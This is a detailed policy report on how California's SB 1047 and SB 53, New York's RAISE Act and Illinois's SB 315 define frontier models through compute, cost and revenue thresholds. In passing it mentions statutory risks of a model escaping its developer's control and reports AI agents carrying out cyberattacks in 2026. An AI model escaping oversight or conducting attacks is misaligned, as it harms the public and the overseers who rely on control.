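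The wording of this condition left a gap. In the final text, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a covered model nor a derivative, although such low-cost fine-tuning is by far the most common kind. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this, and the act required courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. Even under the literal reading, the original developer would still have had to assess the covered model before release, using tests that took account of later modifications by others.

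### A compute figure that could move and a dollar figure that could not

The June amendments also created a way to change the compute figures. The Assembly committee thought 10^26 could prove too high or too low. Better data and designs might make a 10^25 model capable of critical harm, and the committee noted that the European Union had already set its threshold at 10^25. Or 10^26 models might turn out to be harmless, and testing them rigorously would make little sense once models a thousand times larger existed. A higher figure would then keep the regulator from being overwhelmed.

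The final text required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the compute thresholds for initial training and fine-tuning by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The agency had to consider how much compute had been used for models identified as likely to cause critical harm, the thresholds in federal rules, and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the regulations. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original figures would stay in force until it acted. The federal order likewise made 10^26 a default that would last until the responsible agency changed it.

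The California Legislature's final text of SB 1047 required annual updates to the compute thresholds, although the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, has said that updating was largely absent from the final draft. LawAI's description fits the rest of the definition better. The performance test, which would have adjusted automatically, had been removed. The cluster figures had no procedure for revision, and the $100 million and $10 million cost figures could change only with inflation, starting in 2026.

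Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, compares the agency's power to the power the order gave Commerce and notes that the agency could not change the dollar amount. The committee chose this limit deliberately. It foresaw that 10^26 operations might eventually cost less than $100 million while models of that size proved dangerous, and it accepted that the legislature would then have to amend the law.

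The cost condition greatly weakened the agency's power to lower the threshold. At $139 million for 10^26 operations, a model costing $100 million uses about 7.2 × 10^25. If the agency had lowered the compute figure to the European 10^25, the law would still have covered only models above 7.2 × 10^25, because smaller ones would fail the cost condition. With the newer chip, 10^26 operations would cost $83 million, already below the $100 million condition, so lowering the figure would have had no effect. Cheaper computing would therefore have removed the agency's practical ability to lower the threshold, though not its ability to raise it.

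### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the final version by 30 to 9 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom objected to the definition in his veto message. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. For him, the key question was whether a law should be based on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks, whatever its size.

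The industry coalition had raised much the same objection about size in April, and later amendments made the bill more open to it. Legislators had removed the "similar performance" test, the only part of the definition that could have covered a smaller but equally capable model, because companies could not tell what it meant. The agency's power to lower the compute threshold might also have addressed the objection, but the $100 million condition made that power mostly ineffective. Newsom's objection therefore applied more strongly to the cost condition than to the 10^26 threshold, which the agency could have changed.

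Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight and said it left the companies building the most powerful AI without binding restrictions from American policymakers. He complained that the governor's veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and he rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. His argument for the compute figure was still the one he had made in April, that without testing, nobody could rule out dangerous capabilities in models larger than any yet built.

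A test of actual risk would also have been hard to combine with duties that began before training. Until June, the bill included such a test, the "limited duty exemption", for developers who could give reasonable assurance that a planned model would have no hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22" because developers could not know a model's capabilities before training it. The Assembly committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it, leaving size and cost as the only tests of whether the duties applied.

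## California's SB 53 replaces cost with revenue, 2025

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics how California should regulate the most advanced models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. Li had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025, five months after President Trump revoked the federal order.

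Senator Wiener drew on the report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the cost condition. A developer above the threshold has a few duties, and more if its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million.

### What the California report recommended

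The working group wrote that compute thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as a cheap first filter for finding developers who need closer scrutiny. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes this conclusion in a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July. Heim and Koessler had reached much the same view a year earlier.

The group still thought training compute might be the best input-based measure. Alternatives such as data set size or spending are hard to calibrate across developers, and SB 1047's cost condition had this problem.

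The working group was more critical of tests based on company size. It called generic tests of this kind "generally undesirable", in a passage that industry groups later quoted against SB 53. It argued that small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. A size test could also cover huge companies from other industries that were only exploring AI, because total revenue does not separate a company's AI work from the rest of its business.

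The group cited the EU's AI Act as a more flexible approach. The Act's default threshold is 10^25 operations, but the regulator can also consider energy use, benchmark results or whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to a model that falls below the numerical thresholds. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* likewise describes the group's approach as combining several factors, including capability, commercial use and risk.

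Capability and commercial use are more closely related to potential harm than a count of operations is, but a developer can measure them only after training or releasing the model. The group noted that thresholds differ in how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how easy they are to measure and whether outsiders can verify the result. It did not think any single measure would be enough, and it wanted lawmakers to be able to update the numbers and replace the measures altogether.

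### The drafts of July and September

In the version of 8 July 2025, SB 53 applied to any "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. It set no condition on cost or revenue. According to a finding in the draft, the threshold captured the current frontier and only "highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". If that was right, SB 1047's $100 million cost condition would have been redundant.

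The committee's July analysis notes that the threshold matched one of those in the vetoed SB 1047 and was ten times the EU's. It cites these precedents, not the federal order, in explaining the bill's scope.

The committee also wrongly described the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a speed that would require about 100 billion H100 chips. The bill itself correctly used a total number of operations.

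The July draft applied the threshold to the company, not to each model. A company that had trained one model above 10^26 operations would have had to publish a transparency report for every new foundation model it released, including much smaller ones. It would also have had to explain in its safety protocol which models it left out because they posed no material risk of catastrophe.

Wiener then agreed to a second condition, annual gross revenue of more than $100 million. To explain the change, the committee cited the California report's finding that compute alone is an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate, and said it did not want to overburden start-ups. It also noted that Anthropic had recently proposed transparency rules that used the same revenue figure.

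The start-up argument is sound, but the California report gives the amendment little support. The working group saw a compute threshold as the first step before closer scrutiny, and it warned against using ordinary measures of company size. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but not whether its model is dangerous.

Combining the two tests answers one of the group's objections. A retailer with $50 billion in revenue and a small AI project would not have met the compute condition, so its revenue alone could not have brought it under the law. The DeepSeek example is at least as much an objection to the compute threshold, because a company that matches the leading models with far less compute can stay below 10^26 operations however much it earns.

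By 5 September, legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue figure to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists these changes in its analysis for a hearing on 11 September but gives no separate reason for choosing $500 million.

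The September amendments also changed the effect of the revenue test. After the July amendments, a company below the revenue figure had no duties under the bill, but the September amendments gave it a reduced set. The table shows the effect on a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

| Version of SB 53 | Revenue up to $100 million | $100 million to $500 million | Over $500 million |
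|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | All duties | All duties | All duties |
| After the July committee amendments | None | All duties | All duties |
| 5 September and enacted | Basic duties | Basic duties | All duties |

The increase to $500 million narrowed the bill for a company with $300 million in revenue, as the committee describes, but the September version was broader than the previous one for a company with $50 million.

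For the largest companies, the exclusion of smaller models may have mattered more. A large developer no longer had to publish a transparency report for a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, however capable it was. The final bill encourages developers to report safety incidents involving such models, but does not require it.

Replacing cost with revenue did not address the objection in Newsom's SB 1047 veto message that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He signed SB 53 anyway, probably because its duties are much lighter than the earlier bill's and mainly require disclosure.

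Legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

### The enacted definitions

The definitions, each of which builds on the one before, are in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code. The legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces the section.

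| Term | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Foundation model | An AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks |
| Frontier model | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations |
| Frontier developer | A person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold |
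| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year |

A model must meet all three criteria in SB 53's definition of a foundation model. A model trained only on DNA sequences might therefore fall outside the law even if it took 10^26 operations to train, because its data may not be broad enough or its output general enough. The federal order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

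The definition of a frontier model takes the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" from the order, but section 22757.11 does not define an operation. It is therefore unclear whether a combined multiply-and-add step counts as one operation or two, which the BIS proposal would have settled.

A company becomes a frontier developer on the first day of a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The definition has no end date, so a company that has trained one frontier model remains a frontier developer even if its later models are smaller. Most of the duties concern only frontier models, which limits the practical effect of keeping that status.

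The revenue test includes all the revenue of the developer and its affiliates, whether or not it comes from AI. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. A research laboratory with no sales is therefore a large frontier developer if it has trained a frontier model and its parent company has $10 billion in annual revenue. The revenue of an investor with a large stake but no control would not count.

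Because SB 53 uses the preceding year's revenue, a start-up that earned $400 million in 2025 and $3 billion in 2026 has only the basic duties until the end of 2026. But it knows from its accounts on 1 January which duties it has for the coming year.

### What changes when revenue replaces cost

SB 1047's cost condition applied to spending on one model, while SB 53's revenue test covers a whole corporate group, so the two can give opposite results. The costs in this table use the prices worked out for SB 1047, $139 million for 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic and $69 million in 8-bit.

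| Developer | Under SB 1047 | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No revenue, trains with 2 × 10^26 operations for $278 million | All duties | Basic duties |
| $2 billion revenue, trains with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $83 million | No duties | All duties |
| $2 billion revenue, trains with 9 × 10^25 operations for $125 million | No duties | No duties |

A company can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a very large model before it sells anything. SB 53's revenue test is weak here because it does not require such a company to write a safety framework, even though the company can clearly afford to.

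Revenue works better in most other respects. A developer can calculate it without assuming a chip price or a level of utilisation, and outsiders can look it up if the company publishes accounts. Falling computing prices would eventually have shrunk SB 1047's coverage, but they widen SB 53's, because more companies can reach 10^26 operations and each one that does takes on at least the basic duties.

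### Counting later training

The federal order's default applied to a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations and did not specify whether later training counted. SB 53 uses the same words but also counts later training. The total must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's better answers or actions) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

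Legislators added the first version of this rule in July, together with the revenue test. It has become more important as developers have shifted more of their computing power to training after pre-training. If a developer uses 20% of its total this way, about the share reported for DeepSeek's R1, the model crosses the threshold once pre-training exceeds 8 × 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler prefer to count only operations through the end of pre-training, which would put a model at that point a fifth below the threshold.

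The rule gives different results for different training histories:

| Training history | Total operations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training with 8.5 × 10^25, then reinforcement learning with 2 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 | Frontier model |
| Original run with 7 × 10^25, then two successive updates with 2 × 10^25 each | 9 × 10^25, then 1.1 × 10^26 | Frontier model after the second update |
| Base model with 9 × 10^25, then a coding version with 2 × 10^25 more and a separate chat version with 5 × 10^24 more | 1.1 × 10^26 and 9.5 × 10^25 | Only the coding version is a frontier model |
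| Company A trains with 6 × 10^25, then Company B adds 5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Apparently a frontier model, but probably no frontier developer |

As the second row shows, a routine update that used only a fifth of the threshold could make a company a frontier developer, so a developer needs to keep a running total for each line of models. The third row shows that the rule adds up the training behind one model, not everything the company has trained. The base model's operations count towards both versions, but neither version's further training counts towards the other.

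The last row shows a possible gap. Company B's model exceeds 10^26 operations if the original run counts regardless of who carried it out. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used that much. A court could read the two definitions together and attribute the total to Company B, but the more natural reading is that nobody has a frontier developer's duties for this model.

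The same wording protects companies that make small changes to someone else's frontier model. Under SB 1047, anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations would have become the developer of a new one. Under SB 53, a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model apparently has no duties until its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

In September, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked for a clear statement that the original developer is not responsible for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. The enacted definition includes modifications that "the developer applies", so another company's fine-tuning should not add to the original developer's total. But the definition does not assign responsibility for the modified model.

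Some operations remain hard to classify. The European Commission counts the computing that a developer uses to generate unpublished training data, but SB 53's list does not mention it. The list also omits distillation, so a small model trained on a frontier model's outputs can stay below the threshold however much compute the larger model took. The operations that produce a model's answers during reinforcement learning are easier to classify. They should probably count, because the total includes computing "for" reinforcement learning and the method can't work without those answers.

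### Which duties apply to whom

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties concern "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

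The committee's September analysis sets out the duties as follows:

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Every frontier developer |
| Report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer |
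| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer |
| Allow safety staff to report specific and substantial dangers without retaliation | Every frontier developer |
| Write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year | Large frontier developers only |
| Add summaries of risk assessments, and of outside evaluators' involvement, to the transparency report | Large frontier developers only |
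| Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months | Large frontier developers only |
| Give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns | Large frontier developers only |

The basic transparency report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of this requires testing for dangerous capabilities. The developer must explain in its framework how it identifies such capabilities, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased model weights.

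Some accounts of SB 53 leave out the lower tier. In their September letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wrote that the bill applied to models above 10^26 operations only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue. The 5 September version they were criticising already had two tiers. In *California's SB 53*, Glassman describes the act as targeting companies with revenue above $500 million that train, fine-tune or deploy a frontier model. But a company with less revenue can still be a frontier developer, and a company does not become one by deploying another company's model.

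The committee and the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) both describe SB 53's fine of up to $1 million per violation as applying to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to publish a transparency report has broken the law but does not appear to face that fine. Its employees can still sue over retaliation.

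The National Law Review lists an internal channel for raising concerns as a duty of every frontier developer, while the committee describes it as a duty of large ones only. The committee's account is more likely to be right because it follows the bill provision by provision.

### Annual advice instead of a power to change the threshold

The July draft would have let California's Attorney General replace the definition of a large developer by regulation from 1 January 2027, and revise it each year. The 10^26 threshold would have stayed in force until the first regulation. This power was broader than SB 1047's, which let an agency change only the compute figures. The Attorney General could have used a different measure, such as a model's capabilities, as the California report had recommended.

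The Attorney General would have had to consider federal and international thresholds and the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. The draft also favoured simple definitions that a developer could apply before training and outsiders could verify. These last criteria closely follow the working group's list of how thresholds differ.

The Attorney General could not, however, extend the definition to developers with fewer resources or to those well behind the frontier. If such developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to send the legislature a proposal to address it. Even in July, therefore, only legislators could have extended the law to a small company with a dangerous model.

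Legislators removed the power in September and gave the California Department of Technology an advisory role. Each year the department must assess recent evidence and recommend whether and how to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consult widely and consider the standards of other jurisdictions. The committee expected that the department could propose tests based on capability. According to a floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025), this work could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

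Under the federal order, SB 1047 and the July draft, officials could later replace the initial 10^26 figure. Under the enacted law, only legislators can change it. The department can recommend a different number in its annual report, but that is only part of the mechanism for updating thresholds that the California report had recommended.

The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027. It is unclear whether the department had published a draft or opened a consultation by the beginning of December 2026. Its advice could matter beyond California because other states have adopted much of the same text. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), including Cuéllar, expect California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

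A separate review has moved faster. In September 2026, after AI agents carried out a series of cyberattacks, Newsom ordered a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. He released their recommendations on 18 November. The proposals include mandatory independent testing and state power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

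One of the recommendations listed in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which is not included in a count of the operations behind a single model. None of the listed recommendations includes a new compute threshold or revenue figure. Legislators could introduce bills on any of these subjects from 7 December, more than three weeks before the Department of Technology's report was due.

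## New York's RAISE Act drops its cost and distillation tests, 2025–2026

New York legislators began with much the same definition as SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed, and ended with the one in SB 53. Assembly Member Alex Bores introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 5 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced*. The legislature passed it in June. Zvi's blog post *RTFB the RAISE Act* gives the votes as 119 to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate.

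Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and she signed the rewritten version in March 2026. The original used four figures to decide which models and developers it covered, and the rewritten version kept only the threshold of 10^26 operations.

### The definitions of June 2025

The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted a model as a "frontier model" if it was "trained using greater than 10^26 computational operations" at a compute cost above $100 million. A model also counted if it was made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* points out that the final SB 1047 also used the 10^26 and $100 million figures.

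As under SB 1047, developers had to calculate the compute cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. But the New York bill counted only the "final training run", which excluded failed runs and experiments and might also have excluded earlier stages of training. A developer that spent $90 million on pre-training and $20 million on a separate later run could have argued that its model cost less than $100 million.

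The duties applied only to a "large developer", a person or company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A company with a model that passed both the 10^26-operations test and the $100 million model test had already spent enough, so the spending condition mattered only to companies whose frontier models were all distilled.

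Some summaries add the condition that the developer must have spent more than $5 million on a single model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* lists this condition in its description of the original Act, along with annual audits and whistleblower protection. All three provisions come from the New York State Senate's first print of the bill, dated 27 March 2025, and none is in the version that passed. The mistake is easy to make because the Senate website's link to the full text led to the first version, as a reader commenting on Zvi's post found.

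Legislators had moved the $5 million figure from the definition of a developer to the definition of a distilled model. The bill's first print counted a distilled model as a frontier model regardless of cost, so a large developer that spent $500 distilling its flagship model would have needed a safety protocol before releasing the result.

### What the distillation test would have caught

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one's outputs. MultiState notes that AI companies often use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A competitor can also distill a model without permission, as OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, about six weeks before Bores introduced his bill.

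According to Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, legislators included the distillation test so that New York's rules would still apply to a company like DeepSeek. Without it, a developer could have reproduced much of what a model trained with 10^26 operations could do while staying far below the threshold. *NY State Has a New Frontier Model Bill*, posted by a supporter the day the bill was introduced, called the treatment of distillation the biggest difference from earlier SB 1047-style bills.

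If 10^26 operations cost $139 million, the price worked out for SB 1047, then $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. That is about 1/28 of the general threshold and enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 8.6 trillion tokens.

The distillation test would probably not have covered R1, because the larger model being distilled had to have used more than 10^26 operations. In June 2025 Zvi thought only Grok 3 had probably passed that figure, and xAI released it a month after R1. If he was right, DeepSeek had no qualifying model to distill when it trained R1. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) describes the provision as aimed at future models from foreign developers such as DeepSeek.

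Even a future DeepSeek model might not have subjected DeepSeek to any duties. A model distilled for $20 million would have counted as a frontier model, but its developer would not have been a large developer until its total spending on frontier models passed $100 million, which would have taken six models at that price. The distillation test would have had more effect on companies that were already covered. A developer with a $300 million flagship would also have needed a safety protocol for a distilled version that cost $20 million.

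Zvi estimated that in June 2025 there were probably no distilled models that had cost over $5 million and kept similar capabilities. He took this estimate from OpenAI's o3-pro model, so it is weak evidence. o3-pro's forecast for 2029 was that about six American companies would be training models above the general threshold and six more would be distilling above $5 million. Those six distillers would have had no duties until they reached the $100 million total.

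The definition was also limited to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples of the desired output. A developer could build a small, capable model outside the definition by relying on reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used heavily for R1, or on better data and more efficient training. A model distilled from another distilled model would also have fallen outside it, unless the model it copied had passed the 10^26 and $100 million tests.

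Distillation is also less distinct from ordinary training than the definition implied. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that Google researchers devised the original method in 2015 for image and speech recognition, but developers now often use it to create synthetic training data. The New York definition covered training on a larger model's output, but only if the smaller model ended up with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The bill did not specify how to measure similarity, a weakness it shared with SB 1047's abandoned performance test. A developer distilling someone else's model would also have needed to know how much compute and money had gone into it, which companies often keep secret.

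The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, objected instead that a developer who published a model would have to assess and mitigate every risk of any smaller model distilled from it, which it considered impossible. The final bill required less. The developer's testing procedure had to consider whether others could use the model to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, and most cheap distillations would not have counted as frontier models.

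### A signature in December, a replacement in March

AI companies and start-ups urged Hochul to bring the bill closer to California's SB 53, Axios reports. On 9 December 2025 she sent it back to the legislature with the original text crossed out and replaced by SB 53's language, almost word for word. She signed the original bill on 19 December on the understanding that legislators would pass a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes a newly signed law. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity".

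Legislators introduced the amendment in the Assembly on 6 January 2026 and in the Senate, as S 8828, two days later. The second chamber passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The original Act was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law. On a literal reading, its cost and distillation tests were in force for eight days before Hochul signed their replacement. The tests are unlikely to have affected anyone, since both chambers had already passed the new text. The amendment postponed the effective date to 1 January 2027.

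### What legislators removed, kept and imported

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the entire original article and replaced it with a new one.

| Element | Passed June 2025 | Amended March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Kept |
| Compute cost of the model | Over $100 million | No condition | Removed |
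| Distilled models | Covered if the compute cost exceeded $5 million | No separate test | Removed |
| Developer's total compute spending | Over $100 million | No condition | Removed |
| Developer's annual revenue | No condition | Over $500 million, including affiliates, for the fuller duties | From California |
| Later training | Not mentioned | Included in the total | From California |
| Type of model | Any AI model | Foundation model | From California |
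| Start of coverage | After training a frontier model | When training begins | From California |
| Buyer of all rights to a model | Became the large developer | No equivalent rule | Removed |

The cumulative count settles a question that the original left open, whether reinforcement learning and other later training count towards 10^26 operations.

The narrower term "foundation model", by contrast, could reduce the law's coverage. A large enough model trained only on biological data would have met the original definition but, as in California, might not meet the new one.

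Summaries of the amendment often confuse the test for models with the test for developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says that a revenue threshold replaced the "compute-based definition" of a large frontier developer. This is accurate, because a developer's status had depended on its spending on compute. But the definition of a frontier model still depends on compute, as the firm explains further down.

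The 10^26 figure predates the amendment. It appears in the first print, the version that passed and the amended Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists it as part of the original Act. The firm's 2026 note could give the impression that the amendment introduced the figure, because it presents the figure in a section on the amendments without mentioning that it was already in the Act.

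Other accounts combine the old and new tests. Loring (2026) expected the $100 million model test and the distillation test to continue alongside the revenue test, writing in *New York's RAISE Act* four days before legislators introduced the amendment. Eden (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, also paired the revenue test with distillation, although the amendment had been public for two weeks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the original $100 million as annual spending, but the bill counted cumulative spending with no time limit.

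For models trained without distillation, switching from a cost test to a revenue test has the same effects as the move from SB 1047 to SB 53. The examples below show what changes for distilled models.

| Developer | Original Act | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion revenue, distils six models from a frontier model for $20 million each | All duties | No duties |
| $2 billion revenue, trains a flagship for $278 million and distils a small version for $20 million | Duties for both models | Duties for the flagship only |

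### The case for alignment and the critics' reply

The main argument for copying California was that companies would face one set of definitions. The revenue test would create what a source quoted by Loring called "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also praised the Act for harmonising with existing rules when some people feared a patchwork of state laws.

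Federal politics made this argument more pressing. On 11 December 2025, two days after Hochul sent back her changes, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a light national standard. He complained of 50 discordant state standards, a criticism that is harder to make of two states with the same definitions.

Hochul's complaint about specificity does less to explain the new tests. The original $100 million compute-cost test was as specific as the new $500 million revenue test, although calculating compute cost requires more assumptions than calculating revenue. The original text was vaguer in phrases such as "unreasonable risk" and "similar or equivalent capabilities".

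Some people involved suspected a political motive. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources thought a political group funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had scared Governor Hochul by running an advertisement against Bores, a candidate for Congress. Hochul's spokesperson denied that campaign donations affected her decisions.

The amendment removed the distillation test, the only part of the definition that could cover a capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The clearest practical effect is that large American developers no longer have duties for the small models they distil from their flagships. Another source told Lapowsky that the change had "let China off the hook", but that exaggerates the loss, since the original Act would have imposed no duties on a company that only distilled models until it had spent more than $100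 million on them.

The criticism of the revenue test is stronger. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, which is thought to be doing large training runs without earning revenue. The original Act would have applied in full to such a company once it trained a model above both general thresholds. Under the amended Act, it has only the basic duties, as it does under SB 53. The Act does little to enforce even those duties against such a company, because the attorney general can seek the main fines only from large frontier developers.

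Critics also regretted changes unrelated to the definitions. The original version banned the release of models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended Act drops the ban and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

Lapowsky reports that critics saw the New York version as largely redundant for companies already covered in California, because the two states' texts were nearly the same. The final amendment is less redundant than the governor's first proposal. It keeps New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

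### What the financial regulator can change

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will administer the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts the office's power to make rules with California's system, in which a department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. However, the Act does not give the New York office the power to update the 10^26 threshold itself.

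Section 1429 lets the office make rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, but it does not mention changing definitions. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that a regulation can generally clarify a statutory definition but cannot override it. The office could therefore probably decide whether a combined multiply-and-add step counts as one operation or two, or whether to count the computing used to generate training data. It could not lower the threshold to 10^25, restore the distillation test or exempt developers with less than $1 billion in revenue.

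The office can recommend changes in an annual report to the legislature, as California's Department of Technology can. It must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, so the public will be able to see which companies accept that they meet both the compute threshold and the revenue test. A company that fails to file a required statement can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

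The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53. The office's first annual report is due on 1 January 2028.

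## Illinois, other states and the return to federal bills, 2026

Illinois became the third state to adopt the 10^26 threshold when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Mondaq, the House had passed it unanimously in May and the Senate almost unanimously. Later in July, members of Congress from both parties used the same figure in a federal bill that would have displaced much of each of the three state laws.

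### Illinois adds audits

SB 315 copies the two tiers of the California and New York laws, frontier developers and large frontier developers. Most of the duties are similar too, but Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
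| Annual revenue for the upper tier | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start of the duty to publish a safety framework | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Annual independent audits | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |

The late start for frameworks makes little difference to a company that already has to publish one in California. The main new work is the annual audit, in which an auditor must examine the risks of the developer's models and what the developer does to reduce them. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report and give the report to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency or the attorney general on request.

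Earlier bills in California and New York also included audits, but those provisions never became law. Illinois legislators applied the audit requirement to the existing upper tier rather than writing a new test for who needs one. A company with $490 million in revenue could therefore train a model with 10^27 operations and need no audit, while a company with $510 million in revenue and a model trained with just over 10^26 operations would need one every year.

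This use of the figure still fits Heim and Koessler's idea of a first filter, because an auditor will then examine the developer's models.

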